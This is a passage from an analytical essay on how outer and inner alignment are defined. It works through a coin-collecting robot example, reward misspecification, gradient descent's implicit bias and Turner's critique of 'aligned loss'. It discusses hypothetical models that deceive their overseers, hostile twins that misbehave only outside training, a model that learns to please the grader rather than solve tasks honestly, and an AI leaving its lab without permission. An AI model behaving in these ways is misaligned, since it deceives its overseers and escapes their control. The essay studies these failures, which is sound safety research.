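Falling short of the optimum can also be an advantage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which fully optimizing a proxy for outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The required number of bits grows in inverse proportion to the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. In a representative calculation, a chance of one in a trillion requires about 290 gigabytes. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this assumption only by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, so the figure may be far too high for a reward model that generalizes well.

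Another of their theorems is more encouraging. However few bits the designers can convey, optimizing some proxy by some limited amount does better on average than the best policy chosen in ignorance, as long as the policies that look equally good in ignorance sometimes differ in how good they actually are. A loss can therefore fail Hubinger's test badly and still produce useful models if training stops at the right time, though the theorem doesn't specify when that is.

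In a passage that Turner quotes, Richard Ngo argues that the objective function is developers' most powerful tool because samples drawn from it shape an agent's motivations and thinking. Ngo therefore puts less weight on which behaviour would score best. Turner compares the loss to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like it.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, provide some mathematical support. They studied a simple model that chooses among finitely many outputs and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. Suppose two reward functions differ by at most Δ, and only on outputs with a total initial probability of p. After training for any time up to T, the two resulting policies assign probabilities that differ by at most ε to any set of outputs, provided that

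p ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

where B is the length of the longest list of features describing an output, treated as a vector. With B = 1, T = 1 and rewards that disagree as much as possible (Δ = 2), a p below about 4.5 in ten million keeps the policies within 0.01 of each other. One reward function could give burning a house the highest possible score and the other the lowest, and for a while it would make almost no difference.

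Shang and colleagues also found that a reward with the right optimum can be worse to train on than an inaccurate one. Suppose a model initially gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and a useless one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. In the simplest version of their setting, training at first strengthens the mediocre answer 21 times as fast as the excellent one. They proved that this pull toward a mediocre answer can stall progress for an arbitrarily long time. Incorrectly giving the mediocre answer a reward of 0 removes the pull.

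Both results support Ngo's emphasis on the rewards a model actually receives. But the protection from improbable outputs fades quickly with more training, and doubling T to 2 lowers the permitted p to about 2 in a hundred billion. The protection also doesn't cover a system that generates many candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. If one output in a million exploits an error in the reward, a system that draws 16 candidates will almost never find such an output, but one that draws a million will find one 63% of the time.

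## Can outer alignment be narrowed so that generalization is a separate problem?

A loss function can't determine how a model behaves on inputs it never scores. In response, several researchers have proposed definitions of outer alignment that usually test the loss only on the training situations and treat behaviour on other inputs as a separate requirement that needs its own evidence.

### Good behaviour in training and in deployment

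During the 2020 argument over unlimited data, Wentworth agreed that his broad notion of outer alignment could be split into two conditions. The first, which he was willing to call outer alignment, is that the reward function would give good policies a high reward in deployment. The second, robustness, is that policies that perform well in training also perform well in deployment. The coin reward meets the first condition, but the company's mazes fail the second because the policy "go right" performs well in training and badly in deployment.

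Wentworth argued that the two parts guarantee an aligned system if training finds the optimum. That guarantee requires that only good policies get a high reward in deployment. A constant reward of 7 gives good policies a high reward, but it fails this condition because bad policies get the same reward.

The commenter who had raised the lava example thought this was the useful way to divide the problem, but preferred a different wording. In their wording, a reward function is outer aligned if it incentivizes good behaviour on the training distribution. Inner alignment, or robustness, means that the learned policy behaves well on the deployment distribution. The second condition doesn't mention reward, so a developer who secured good behaviour in deployment some other way could do without outer alignment. In a variant of the proposal, inner alignment only requires the policy to avoid catastrophes,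 so its role is to make the model safe, while outer alignment makes it useful.

The coin reward passes this behavioural test because both optimal policies fetch the coin in every training maze. The "go right" policy fails the second condition when the customer drops a coin in a dead end. A reward of 100 points for walking into lava also passes the behavioural test if no training environment contains lava. That looked absurd when the same reward function was also used to judge the trained robot. Here, a robot that walks into lava in deployment fails the second condition regardless of the points it would have earned.

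Hostile twins don't violate the first condition if the loss and the behaviour are judged on the same inputs, because a twin that agrees with a good model on all of those inputs also behaves well on them. But policies that tie for the lowest loss can still behave differently in training. A policy that breaks a vase on its way to the coin can be optimal and do harm in the training houses, so the reward fails if every optimal policy has to behave well, though developers can see this failure.

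The commenter considered this an important advantage because behaviour in training is easier to check than behaviour in all possible situations. If people watch a robot in 10,000 random training mazes and see nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such mazes. But they learn almost nothing about how it will behave in the customer's maze. Good behaviour there depends almost entirely on the second condition, and nobody can sample from deployment before it happens.

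Neither condition requires the model to be an optimizer. *Levels of goals and alignment* describes two separate types of inner alignment, one for goals that fail to carry over to new environments and one for mesa-optimizers. *Outer vs inner misalignment* instead sorts failures by their main cause, calling them outer if the cause is incorrect training rewards and inner if it is inductive biases. The essay calls this a rough classification because both factors contribute to everything a policy does. For example, the coin robot's failure counts as inner because every reward it received was correct, but better mazes would have prevented it.

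### A strict preference for aligned policies

Jacob Hilton frames outer alignment as a problem of data quality in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run*. For reinforcement learning, he requires that some aligned policy earn more average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy.

In the company's original mazes, "go to the coin" and "go right" both earn a reward of 1. Since the aligned policy doesn't earn more than the unaligned one, the reward fails Hilton's condition, but it passes the behavioural one. On the natural reading of Hilton's condition, "go right" is unaligned because of what it would do outside these mazes. If "aligned" covered only behaviour in training, "go right" would count as aligned and the two tests would be nearly the same.

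Read naturally, Hilton's condition is equivalent to Hubinger's January 2020 definition whenever an optimum exists, with the loss averaged over the training distribution. If an aligned policy outperforms every unaligned one, no unaligned policy can be optimal. Conversely, if an optimum exists and only aligned policies reach it, each of those policies outperforms every unaligned one. Hilton's condition works better when there is no optimum. For example, a reward for speed with no upper limit satisfies Hubinger's definition vacuously, but it fails Hilton's condition if for every careful robot there is a faster reckless one.

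The problem of multiple optimal policies therefore returns. Moving the coin to the left in one maze in a thousand lowers the average reward of "go right" to 0.999 and breaks that tie. But a hostile policy that acts as intended in every maze the training distribution can produce, and misbehaves only in other mazes, still earns an average reward of 1.

One of Hilton's readers made this objection in general terms, saying that "data doesn't specify generalization" because many policies achieve any given training loss and some of them are bad. The reader also pointed out that saying data "favour" a behaviour could mean either that the behaviour is labelled as better or that training on the labels produces it. A powerful model, the reader added, could learn goals from the data that bear no simple relation to the labels. Hilton answered that his wording was informal and that he hadn't meant to play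 down robustness.

Another reader objected to separating outer alignment from generalization, arguing that nobody can build a system that generalizes poorly and fix that afterwards, so work on outer alignment has to include how the system will generalize. Hilton had some sympathy for this view, but considered it an argument against splitting up alignment at all, not against thinking about data quality.

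His condition is most useful for finding errors in feedback. If graders misjudge a random 5% of attempts, a robot that always succeeds still scores higher (0.95) than one that always fails (0.05). But if they accept a printed picture of a coin more reliably than a real coin, a robot that presents the picture scores higher than one that presents the coin. Developers can look for the second kind of error by having experts regrade a sample. Hilton worries that such mundane mistakes could ruin an otherwise perfect method. He thinks the right precautions depend on how much data alignment will need, since developers may have to choose between a lot of cheap data and a little good data. According to one reader, Google already employs thousands of professional raters and trains them on a 200-page handbook about what makes a good search result.

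### Grading every training situation

In an appendix to *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner reports how another researcher, Daniel Ziegler, thinks about the split. Ziegler wants two guarantees:

- People can evaluate and grade every possible training situation that the AI can understand.
- The AI makes an adequate, or at least non-catastrophic, decision in every possible deployment situation.

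The first guarantee corresponds roughly to outer alignment, but it is about the graders rather than an optimum. It fails if the robot can tell a printed coin from a real one and the people grading it can't, even if the robot has never tried to fool them with one. However, correct grades don't distinguish between solutions that score equally well in training. "Go right" and the hostile twins get correct grades throughout training, and only the second guarantee excludes them.

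Developers can test the first guarantee by planting known mistakes and counting how many the graders catch. The second covers every possible situation, so developers can refute it by finding one catastrophe but can't establish it with any amount of ordinary testing.

Turner doubts that an AI needs to behave adequately in every possible situation, since there has probably never been a human who would. He would rather have an AI that starts out nice and wants to stay nice, because it would avoid situations in which it expected to go wrong. This depends on the AI recognizing those situations. The railway agent that Cross and colleagues studied, for example, pursued the one outcome it had misjudged.

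He also has a mostly theoretical worry that demanding extreme robustness could backfire. Developers might generate artificial situations in which an AI would leave its lab without permission, and penalize it for leaving. In one of these, the AI believes that somebody outside will die before permission arrives. An aligned AI that cares about people leaves to help, and the penalty makes it less aligned because it becomes less likely to help in future.

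Ziegler's frame draws on Christiano's idea of low-stakes alignment, which replaces the second guarantee with an assumption about the world. The assumption is that no small number of decisions matters much, so people can collect new data and retrain the AI before its mistakes add up. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions.

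If a missed coin counts as a loss of 1 and k is 100, then, ignoring constant factors, the bound after a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it falls to 0.01 per decision. But if one decision can burn down a house worth a million coins, the bound after 100 million decisions is 10,000 coins per decision, which is useless. Retraining would fix a robot that ignores coins on the left, but it would happen only after the first house had burned down.

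Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for gradient descent on convex losses, which are bowl-shaped. Neural network losses aren't convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them as long as an aligned model is easy for gradient descent to find. That condition may fail when a loss has many optima, because gradient descent could find an unaligned one instead. If every maze is new, an algorithm could keep finding models that fit all the past mazes and fail in the next one, so the robot would miss every coin however often the company retrained it.

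*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* contains a weaker definition, which only requires outcomes to be good enough if the actual AI maximized the reward as well as it could. The camera that mistakes pictures for coins is adequate for a robot that has no way to get a picture, but stops being adequate once the company fits an arm that can work a printer. Developers may also use the AI to help with the grading, because the grading only has to withstand this AI, not every possible one.

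That makes outer alignment something developers could partly test, by having the robot search for high-scoring behaviour and examining what it finds. They would have to repeat the test for each more capable robot. Ties are also still a problem, because a robot can maximize the coin reward whether or not it breaks the vase. The inner half of the definition requires the AI to robustly try to maximize the reward, including in novel circumstances. A footnote says that the reward may not apply in some of those circumstances, such as when the robot looks for coins on a beach, but sets the issue aside.

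### Scoring a policy everywhere

A proposal from December 2022 puts the dividing line somewhere else. It starts from a function J that scores a complete policy, including what the policy would do in situations that never come up in training. Two steps follow:

1. *Reward specification:* find a J such that every policy within ε of the highest possible score is desirable.
2. *Adequate policy learning:* find a policy whose score is actually within ε of the highest.

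If both steps succeed, the learned policy is desirable. The proposal leaves Hubinger's word "trying" out of its definition, on the grounds that there seems to be no clean way to define honest incompetence that excludes policies which accidentally kill everyone.

Because the definition includes ε, the argument also applies to models that fall short of the optimum. The definition allows many optimal or near-optimal policies as long as all of them are desirable, which rules out some obvious choices of J. For example, J can't be an average over all mazes, because any realistic ε would admit a twin that misbehaves in just one of them. J can instead score the worst case. With the earlier penalty of a million units for a fire, any ε between 1 and 1,000,000 then admits the perfect robot and the clumsy one but excludes the arsonist.

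Generalization is now part of the second step. Training only estimates J from a finite sample, so the many solutions that fit the training data are still the main obstacle. The proposed solution is to prove bounds on J for the finished policy, using methods such as model checking, which can show that a program satisfies a rule on all inputs without trying each one.

The author was sceptical of looking for misalignment inside the network instead. A detector that reacts to how a policy is encoded can flag one network and pass another that makes the same moves. The two "go right" robots from the first section, one planning routes and the other reading a table, are such a pair. Training against the detector could leave the harmful policy unchanged but encode it in a form the detector misses.

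One reader objected that the proposal moves all the problems usually called inner alignment, such as deception, into the specification of J. The author replied that J needs no special way to detect deception, because a deceptive policy that is bad must do something bad on some trajectory, and J only has to detect that act. Another reader thought it extremely likely that some policies could do bad things that J would fail to detect. The author agreed that this would be a failure, but considered it a failure of the first step.

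The author also named "realistically defining the environment" as a difficulty in the first step. J depends on what a policy would do in every situation, so defining it requires a formal model of the world. If a policy can detect a difference between the model and reality, it can behave perfectly in every modelled situation and still destroy the real world.

In reply, the author conjectured that the damage is limited by how far the model is from reality, so that a 1% difference could cause at most a 1% chance of failure. This is true if the difference is measured over whole histories under the deployed policy, because then the probability of any event, including a catastrophe, can differ by at most 1% between the model and reality. It isn't true if the difference is measured at each step, because an independent 1% chance of error per step gives a 63% chance of at least one error over 100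 steps. A capable policy might also steer towards situations where the model is wrong. The author suggested using a set of world models and judging each policy by the model in which it does worst, which helps only if reality is close to some model in the set.

A programmer can write down a complete world model for a maze on a 100-square grid, so a proof about J could be meaningful there, but nobody has such a model of a customer's house. The author was unusually optimistic about getting interpretable world models from machine learning, while the reader who raised the problem thought it was hopeless to define the environment that robustly.

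### Many requirements instead of one loss

Besides their method of testing a finished model, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a new training objective. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from random examples. The aim is to minimize the probability that the model's expected loss on a randomly drawn requirement exceeds the maximum acceptable loss for that requirement.

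A model gains nothing by reducing a loss below its threshold. If two requirements each have a threshold of 0.1, a model with losses of 0.09 and 0.09 meets both, while a model with losses of 0 and 0.15 violates one. The new objective therefore prefers the first model, even though the second has a lower average loss. In the self-driving example, optimizing the average can let slightly better prediction of routine driving hide a much worse response to rare hazards.

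For the coin robot, the collection could include separate requirements for reaching coins on the right, reaching coins on the left and leaving heaters alone. The policy "go right" violates the second requirement, no matter how rare left-hand coins are in the training mazes.

A second test of finished models takes less work than the one described earlier and is more sensitive. It requires the model to pass every requirement drawn. To check whether a model's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements, developers draw 120 requirements, with 35 new examples of each. A model that fails this badly has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. A twin that fails every example on exactly 5% of the requirements, which the earlier test could miss, passes only about 0.2% of the time. A twin that fails on a millionth of the requirements almost always passes. A good model can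 also fail if its loss is right at a threshold. If developers use the results to change the model, they have to draw new requirements to test it again.

The framework's main result about training shows how to satisfy many requirements at once. It rests on two assumptions:

- A single model in the class satisfies essentially every requirement with a margin of at least γ.
- For any weighting of the training requirements, the training procedure finds a model whose weighted average expected loss is within ξ of the lowest possible, where ξ is smaller than γ.

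The procedure starts with equal weights and trains a model on the weighted average. It then tests the model on a fresh example from each requirement and multiplies each requirement's weight by e^(η × (loss − threshold)), where η is a small constant. Requirements whose loss exceeds the threshold gain weight, and the next round trains another model on the new average. The final system contains the models from all the rounds and picks one at random each time somebody uses it.

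Write ρ for γ − ξ and n for the number of training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, with η = ρ/2, the system satisfies every training requirement with at least ρ/4 to spare, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

32 × log((n + 1)/δ) / ρ² rounds

With 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 24,355 rounds, and each round requires training a model. Fewer might be enough in practice, but even a lenient ρ of 0.5 gives 975 rounds.

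The second assumption is strong because it concerns expected losses, not losses on a sample, and so already includes ordinary generalization to new examples of a known requirement. The paper presents it as an assumption about the training procedure and doesn't claim that gradient descent always satisfies it. The guarantee also covers only the system's average behaviour. If one model in a thousand always rams the heater and the rest never do, the average loss on the heater requirement is 0.001, which may be well within the threshold.

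Many different models can satisfy all the training requirements, and the theorem doesn't show which of them would also satisfy new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say a bound is available for a finite class of models, at least when the expected losses are known exactly. It extends the earlier bound, which covers a single model fixed in advance, to every model in the class at once. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, keeping the error below 0.1 this way would take more than 500 billion requirements.

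The framework also makes outer alignment depend on which requirements are in the collection and how much probability each is assigned. Even thousands of requirements could leave out something important if most are near-duplicates. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones by studying how models fail, but the agent might share the blind spots of the model it is testing. For example, if neither recognizes a leaking heater, the agent may never test for one, however many requirements it generates.

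## Should the definition cover the training algorithm's bias as well as the loss?

The narrower definitions of outer alignment leave out the training algorithm, although it determines which of many equally good solutions a developer gets. Several proposals include it. The mildest is to express the algorithm's bias as a second objective alongside the loss, and the most radical is to stop asking whether a loss function is aligned.

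### The bias as a second objective

Suppose that among all the weights with zero loss, training always finds the ones that minimize some function R:

minimize R(w) over all w with L(w) = 0

Suppose a training algorithm picks a solution with the lowest value of some function R among those that minimize the loss L. Gradient descent on a linear model does this when it starts from zero, with the sum of the squared weights as R. We could then call the pair (L, R) aligned if every solution that meets both conditions is trying to do what we want.

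The proof about hostile twins doesn't always apply to this definition, because a twin with the same loss may have a higher R. Suppose R is the length of the shortest program for a policy, and that, as before, "go right" takes 5 bits and "go to the coin" takes 20. In the company's original mazes, the pair of loss and R fails the definition because R selects "go right". If the coins are in random places, "go right" no longer has zero loss. A hostile twin of "go to the coin" needs extra bits to specify when to turn hostile and what to do then, so R selects "go to the coin".

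*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives reasons to doubt that simplicity is this helpful in general. Its author knows of no way to show that misaligned models must be more complex than harmless ones. A model that predicts human text already has to describe people who make plans and pursue goals, so it may need few extra bits to pursue a goal of its own. A short piece of inserted code might also make any harmless model treacherous.

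Favouring fast programs instead of short ones doesn't clearly help. A plain look-up table has no room for planning, but it usually isn't the smallest circuit for a task. A table for 20 binary inputs needs 1,048,576 rows, and each further input doubles that, so a clever algorithm is usually much smaller. Levin complexity, which combines program length and running time, adds one bit for every doubling of the running time, so a calculation that takes a billion times as long adds only about 30 bits. Even under a harsher penalty on time, a system that has to run for years, such as one that controls traffic, could spread a long calculation over those years.

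People might want training to minimize one of these measures, but gradient descent may not minimize any R. For a single data set, we can always construct an R that training minimizes by setting it to 0 for the weights that training found and 1 for all others. But we can't write down that R without training first, so a useful R has to work for many data sets.

Sometimes none does. Take a single unit with three weights, which outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Train it with squared error on two examples:

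- input (1, 0, 0), right answer 2
- input (0, 3, 0), right answer 3

The loss is zero when w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, whatever w₃ is. Neither example involves w₃, so gradient descent from zero weights never changes it and ends at (2, 1, 0). (This treats the unit as active when the sum is exactly zero, since otherwise training could not start.)

We can add a third example, with input (−1, 1, 1) and correct answer 0. The weights (2, 1, 0) still fit all three examples, because the sum for the new input is −1 and the unit outputs zero. But w₂ grows faster than w₁ early in training, so the sum is positive for a few steps, and gradient descent corrects the error partly by lowering w₃. With a step size of 0.1, w₃ has reached −0.134 by the time w₁ is large enough that the sum is no longer positive. From then on the unit outputs zero on the new input, so that example has no further effect, and training ends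 at (2, 1, −0.134).

If R explains the result with two examples, its value at (2, 1, 0) can't be higher than at (2, 1, −0.134). If R also explains the result with three examples, its value at (2, 1, 0) can't be lower. The two values must then be equal, so R explains neither choice.

Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir proved in 2021 that this is a general problem. They showed that for a single unit of this kind with squared error, no function of the weights exactly describes which solution gradient flow finds, although an approximate description exists. In the example, the size of the weights is a good approximation because w₃ ends up close to zero.

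In 2020, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen described a case where size is a terrible approximation. The task is to complete a table with two rows and two columns. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right entry is 0, and the top left entry is unknown. The model is a product of several matrices. Any number in the top left gives zero loss, and 0 would make the table smallest. But under gradient flow from a suitable start, the table's determinant never changes sign. The determinant is

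top left × bottom right − top right × bottom left

Suppose the determinant starts out positive. Once the three known entries are within 0.01 of their right values, the product of the top right and bottom left entries is at least 0.98, and the bottom right entry is at most 0.01 in size. The missing top left entry must then be at least 98 in size, or at least 998 if the errors are within 0.001. As the loss approaches zero, this entry grows without limit, and so does every norm (a standard measure of a matrix's size). Razin and Cohen suggested that training instead favours low rank, meaning matrices whose rows are nearly multiples of each other.

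One could treat G, the sum of the absolute sizes of the gradients, as gradient descent's true objective, because gradient descent stops changing the weights when every gradient is zero. The inner alignment of gradient descent would then depend on how well lowering G also lowers the loss. Two runs from different starting weights might both bring G to zero, one at the lowest possible loss and the other at a worse local minimum. Both would have fully achieved gradient descent's objective, but only the first would have achieved our objective of minimizing the loss.

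However, gradient descent doesn't reliably lower G. For the loss ½(1 − ab)², gradient descent with small steps from a = b = 0.1 passes through a = b = 0.5 on its way to a = b = 1, and G rises from 0.198 at the first point to 0.75 at the second. G is also zero at every zero-loss solution, so it can't explain why training reaches (1, 2) rather than (3.4, 0.8) in the two-weight problem.

### Trading loss against complexity

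Using R as a tie-breaker assumes that training reaches zero loss and only then takes R into account. Real training may stop at a solution with a slightly higher loss because the bias favours it. Bayesian statistics models this trade-off. It gives every setting of the weights a starting probability, called the prior, and multiplies it by e^(−nL), where L is the average loss on n data points. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

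The probability of a region of weights depends on how low the loss is there and on how much room there is, meaning how many nearby weights do almost as well. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this room with a number λ. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a lower λ means more room. Differences in loss much smaller than 1/n hardly affect the probability, so the volume that matters is about n^(−λ). Multiplying this by e^(−nL) and taking the negative logarithm gives an approximate score, where a lower score means a higher probability:

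nL + λ log n

Suppose the company moves the coin out of the way in 1% of its training mazes. "Go to the coin" has a loss of 0 and, say, a λ of 50. "Go right" has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 20.

| Training mazes (n) | Score of "go to the coin" | Score of "go right" | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 345.4 | 148.2 | Go right |
| 10,000 | 460.5 | 284.2 | Go right |
| 31,000 | 517.1 | 516.8 | Go right, barely |
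| 100,000 | 575.6 | 1,230.3 | Go to the coin |

The optimal policy becomes the more probable one only once the company has about 31,000 mazes. At 10,000 mazes, the odds in favour of "go right" are about e^176 to 1. If the company had moved the coin in only one maze in a million, it would need about 600 million mazes. In the original mazes, where the two policies have the same loss, "go right" is more probable by a factor of n³⁰, which grows as the company collects more mazes of the same kind. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' warning about simplistic and dangerous solutions concerns the same trade-off.

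The score can also fail to distinguish between solutions. In the problem with the single condition w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, every zero-loss solution has a λ of ½, so they all have the same score and only the prior distinguishes them. The same may be true of an aligned robot and an otherwise identical robot that turns hostile only in mazes outside the training distribution.

It is unclear how well this describes gradient descent, which follows one path through the weights instead of spreading probability over all of them. Researchers who extended the theory to reinforcement learning predicted that agents would start with simple policies that earn much less than the best possible reward, then move to more complex policies that earn more. They saw this happen in stages in a small gridworld, a maze-like test environment, where the agent's shortfall in reward dropped sharply while an estimate of λ rose.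 The formula predicts this order if further training acts like further data, which is an assumption and not part of the theorem.

The formula also has no term for the optimizer, so it can't account for gradient descent and Adam reaching different solutions to the two-weight problem.

### The probability that a procedure produces an aligned model

A more direct definition covers the whole training procedure and doesn't require a formula for the bias. The procedure consists of a fixed architecture, distribution of starting weights, data source, loss, optimizer and stopping rule. It is aligned to within δ if it produces an aligned model with probability at least 1 − δ.

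A definition that also covers the training algorithm's bias avoids several of the earlier problems. Hostile twins don't matter if training almost never produces them. The definition still applies when training doesn't reach an optimum or the loss has none, as with cross-entropy on data that a network can classify perfectly. It also gives "most models" a meaning by weighting each model by how often training produces it.

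In principle, developers can estimate the probability by repeating the training. If 60 independent runs all produce aligned models, they can be 95% confident that the procedure fails less than about 5% of the time. But they have to be able to recognize a misaligned model, and a deceptive one could pass the same test in all 60 runs. Developers are also unlikely to train a frontier model 60 times for this purpose.

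The cost is that we can no longer judge the loss alone. Take the two-weight problem again and call a model safe if it predicts less than 2.25 on the input (1, 0). If gradient descent starts at (s₁, s₂), it ends with

w₁ = 1 + 0.8s₁ − 0.4s₂

which is also its prediction on (1, 0). Suppose each starting weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the model is almost certain to be safe. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability is 92%, and with 3 it is 68%. The loss, the data and the optimizer are the same each time, so the question "Is this loss aligned?" has no answer until someone specifies the starting weights.

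For language models, reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already been trained. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* is part of a research programme on the alignment of models just before reinforcement learning begins. One idea the group illustrates is that a behaviour that is already common gains more from training.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 1% of the time, solves it by pleasing the grader 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both successful strategies earn a reward of 1. Under exact gradient ascent on the expected reward, each strategy's score inside the model rises at a rate proportional to how often the model already uses it. By the time the average reward reaches 99%, the model pleases the grader about 97% of the time and is honest about 2% of the time. The ratio between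 the two strategies has grown from 2 to 1 to about 50 to 1, even though they earn the same reward. If the starting percentages had been swapped, the model would have become honest about 97% of the time instead.

Even identical starting weights may not determine the result. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times with different random seeds. Every run used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, mostly questions about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Before training, it always said it was Qwen, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some copies said they were Llama-3, and one said it was the Guardian Angel of China. Many claimed to have feelings, though many copies also answered "yes" to almost any question.

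Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project. Each copy set its own reward, so the runs didn't produce different optima of one fixed reward function. But they do show that a precisely described procedure may still produce a wide range of models, in which case a definition could give at most a probability.

Developers can also use this variety. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* discusses a method that trains, say, 100 models, acts only when they all agree, and otherwise asks people for feedback. If at least one model is aligned and always right, the misaligned ones can prevent an action but can't cause a bad one. If each training run independently has an even chance of producing such a model, the chance that ten runs produce none is less than 0.1%.

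But the runs may share a bias. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents consistently learned to go right across random seeds, so a hundred of them might well all go right and leave the coin behind. Requiring the runs to agree protects against a bias only if at least one run lacks it.

A judgment about a training procedure may also stop being true as soon as a developer changes the step size, whereas Hubinger wanted his work to stay relevant after particular architectures fall out of use.

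### Training stories

A failure rate alone doesn't explain why a procedure works or when it might stop working. In Hubinger's 2021 framework, developers support their training goal with a training rationale, an explanation of why training will produce the model they hope for and not something else. He calls the goal and rationale together a training story.

For the coin robot, the goal could be a robot that recognizes coins, plans a route to the nearest one and has no other aims. The rationale could be that coins are in random places, that rules like "go right" therefore lose reward, and that agents trained on such levels have later fetched coins elsewhere. The loss is one of several causes in this story. Critics can challenge any step, for example by pointing out that the rationale doesn't rule out a robot that wants to please its grader.

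*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* quotes Hubinger, who thinks the biggest mistake in the original "inner" and "outer" terminology was to presume that one builds an aligned model by finding an aligned loss function and then aiming for a model that optimizes for it. A training story can have a different goal.

Developers trained GPT-3 to predict text, but few people would want a model that tries to minimize its prediction errors by any available means. Turner quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope, who points out that people can easily prompt GPT-3 to pick hard examples for its own future training, which works against low prediction error. GPT-3 is therefore not inner aligned by the usual definitions, but this is hardly a fault.

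Hubinger also gave Turner a looser version of the split between outer and inner alignment, in which the training goal is a model with the same goal that the reward function describes. For example, if the reward is for getting gold coins, developers aim for an agent that cares about gold coins for their own sake.

Turner tested this version on an example much like the coin robot. A person watches a robot through one-way glass and presses a reward button when it reaches a gold coin. The robot could fool the person by replacing the window with a screen that shows a false picture, so the reward process has a bad optimum. Under the looser version, this optimum need not matter, because nobody is trying to train a robot that maximizes button presses. Turner wrote Hubinger's side of the discussion himself, but Hubinger called it a reasonable representation of his view. In it, Hubinger agrees that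 developers technically don't have to worry about the false picture, but thinks that in practice they should. He expects them to need more reward data to rule out an interest in silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception during training.

Turner also concluded that if the reward function only has to look to its designer like a description of the goal, inductive bias mostly determines whether training produces the right model. This looser definition makes outer alignment much easier to achieve, but for the same reason, knowing that it has been achieved gives us little information about the trained model.

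A persuasive rationale can still fall short of a safety argument. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* reports conversations with researchers who tried to rule out one particular account of how misaligned models arise. One planned to give models a low tolerance for risk early in training, before they could learn to deceive. Another thought the problem didn't apply to models that only predict text.

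The author objected that these accounts are only illustrations. A rich class of models contains some dangerous ones, and a powerful search keeps the few models that score extremely well. Some of those few will be dangerous, so there is some chance of getting a dangerous one. The author wants an argument that this chance is extremely low, and blocking one route to a bad result doesn't show that. By that standard, the story about the coin robot is a hypothesis with some experimental support.

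### Turner's case against "aligned loss"

Turner would go further and drop the idea that a loss function can be aligned with a goal. He distinguishes four things people mean by a loss: the physical computation that produces a number, the mathematical function it approximates, a function that "represents" somebody's goal, and an agent that cares about low loss. He would still talk about the computation and the mathematical function. He would describe the thinking we want in the AI and how the loss would produce it, instead of asking whether the loss represents a goal.

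A reward can be good because of what it teaches, even if maximizing it would produce the wrong behaviour. For example, to teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, a trainer first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws slightly. A dog that maximized treats for small lifts would be useless, but the treats help it learn to stand. Inoculation prompting similarly trains a model on bad answers in a way that reduces how much bad behaviour it learns in general.

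Turner also notes that nobody has written down an objective that would be safe for a highly capable agent to maximize, even for an apparently simple task like copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Turner thinks these failures are evidence that researchers have been asking for the wrong thing, because a safe objective of this kind may be unnecessary. The failures could also mean that alignment is very hard.

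Turner's most unusual argument is about people. The brain has reward circuits, but people don't generally live to activate them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximizing his future reward. Turner also cites a medical case of a woman who could stimulate an electrode in her brain and came to neglect her family, health and hygiene. He concludes that human reward circuits are not outer aligned, that most people are not inner aligned to them, and that human values came from these two failures together.

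He estimates that this is about one bit of evidence against the outer and inner approach, enough to move someone from even odds to 2 to 1 against it. That estimate may be too high, because whatever process formed human values would have produced values that humans approve of, so it isn't surprising that the actual process did. The case does show that a learning system with a reward signal can end up caring about other things, but this was never in much doubt.

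Turner wrote a dialogue in which an imagined defender of outer alignment replies to him. Several of the replies are good:

- *Some objectives are safer than others.* Two reward functions may both have bad optima, but one may be harder to exploit. Turner answers that such differences disappear under strong enough optimization.
- *Directly rewarding success often works.* A chess program learns well from a reward for winning, and its designer doesn't need a theory of how it learns. Turner agrees about chess, where a program can see the whole board and check who won, but doubts that the same approach suits a general AI system.
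- *Researchers know a lot about optimal policies.* Turner has himself proved a theorem about how to keep the same optimal policies when the discount rate changes. He would now set such results aside, because being able to reason precisely about a quantity doesn't make it the right one to study.
- *Nobody understands gradient descent well enough to use it as a chisel.* Turner admits that a precise theory is unlikely to arrive in time. He still expects easy gains from studying what rewards teach, and said he would become more pessimistic if about a year passed without experimentally confirmed insights from this approach.

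His answer about safer objectives seems too hasty. Real training applies only limited optimization, and Marklund and colleagues' theorem shows that limited optimization of an imperfect proxy can be beneficial. An objective that can be optimized further before it breaks down is therefore an improvement.

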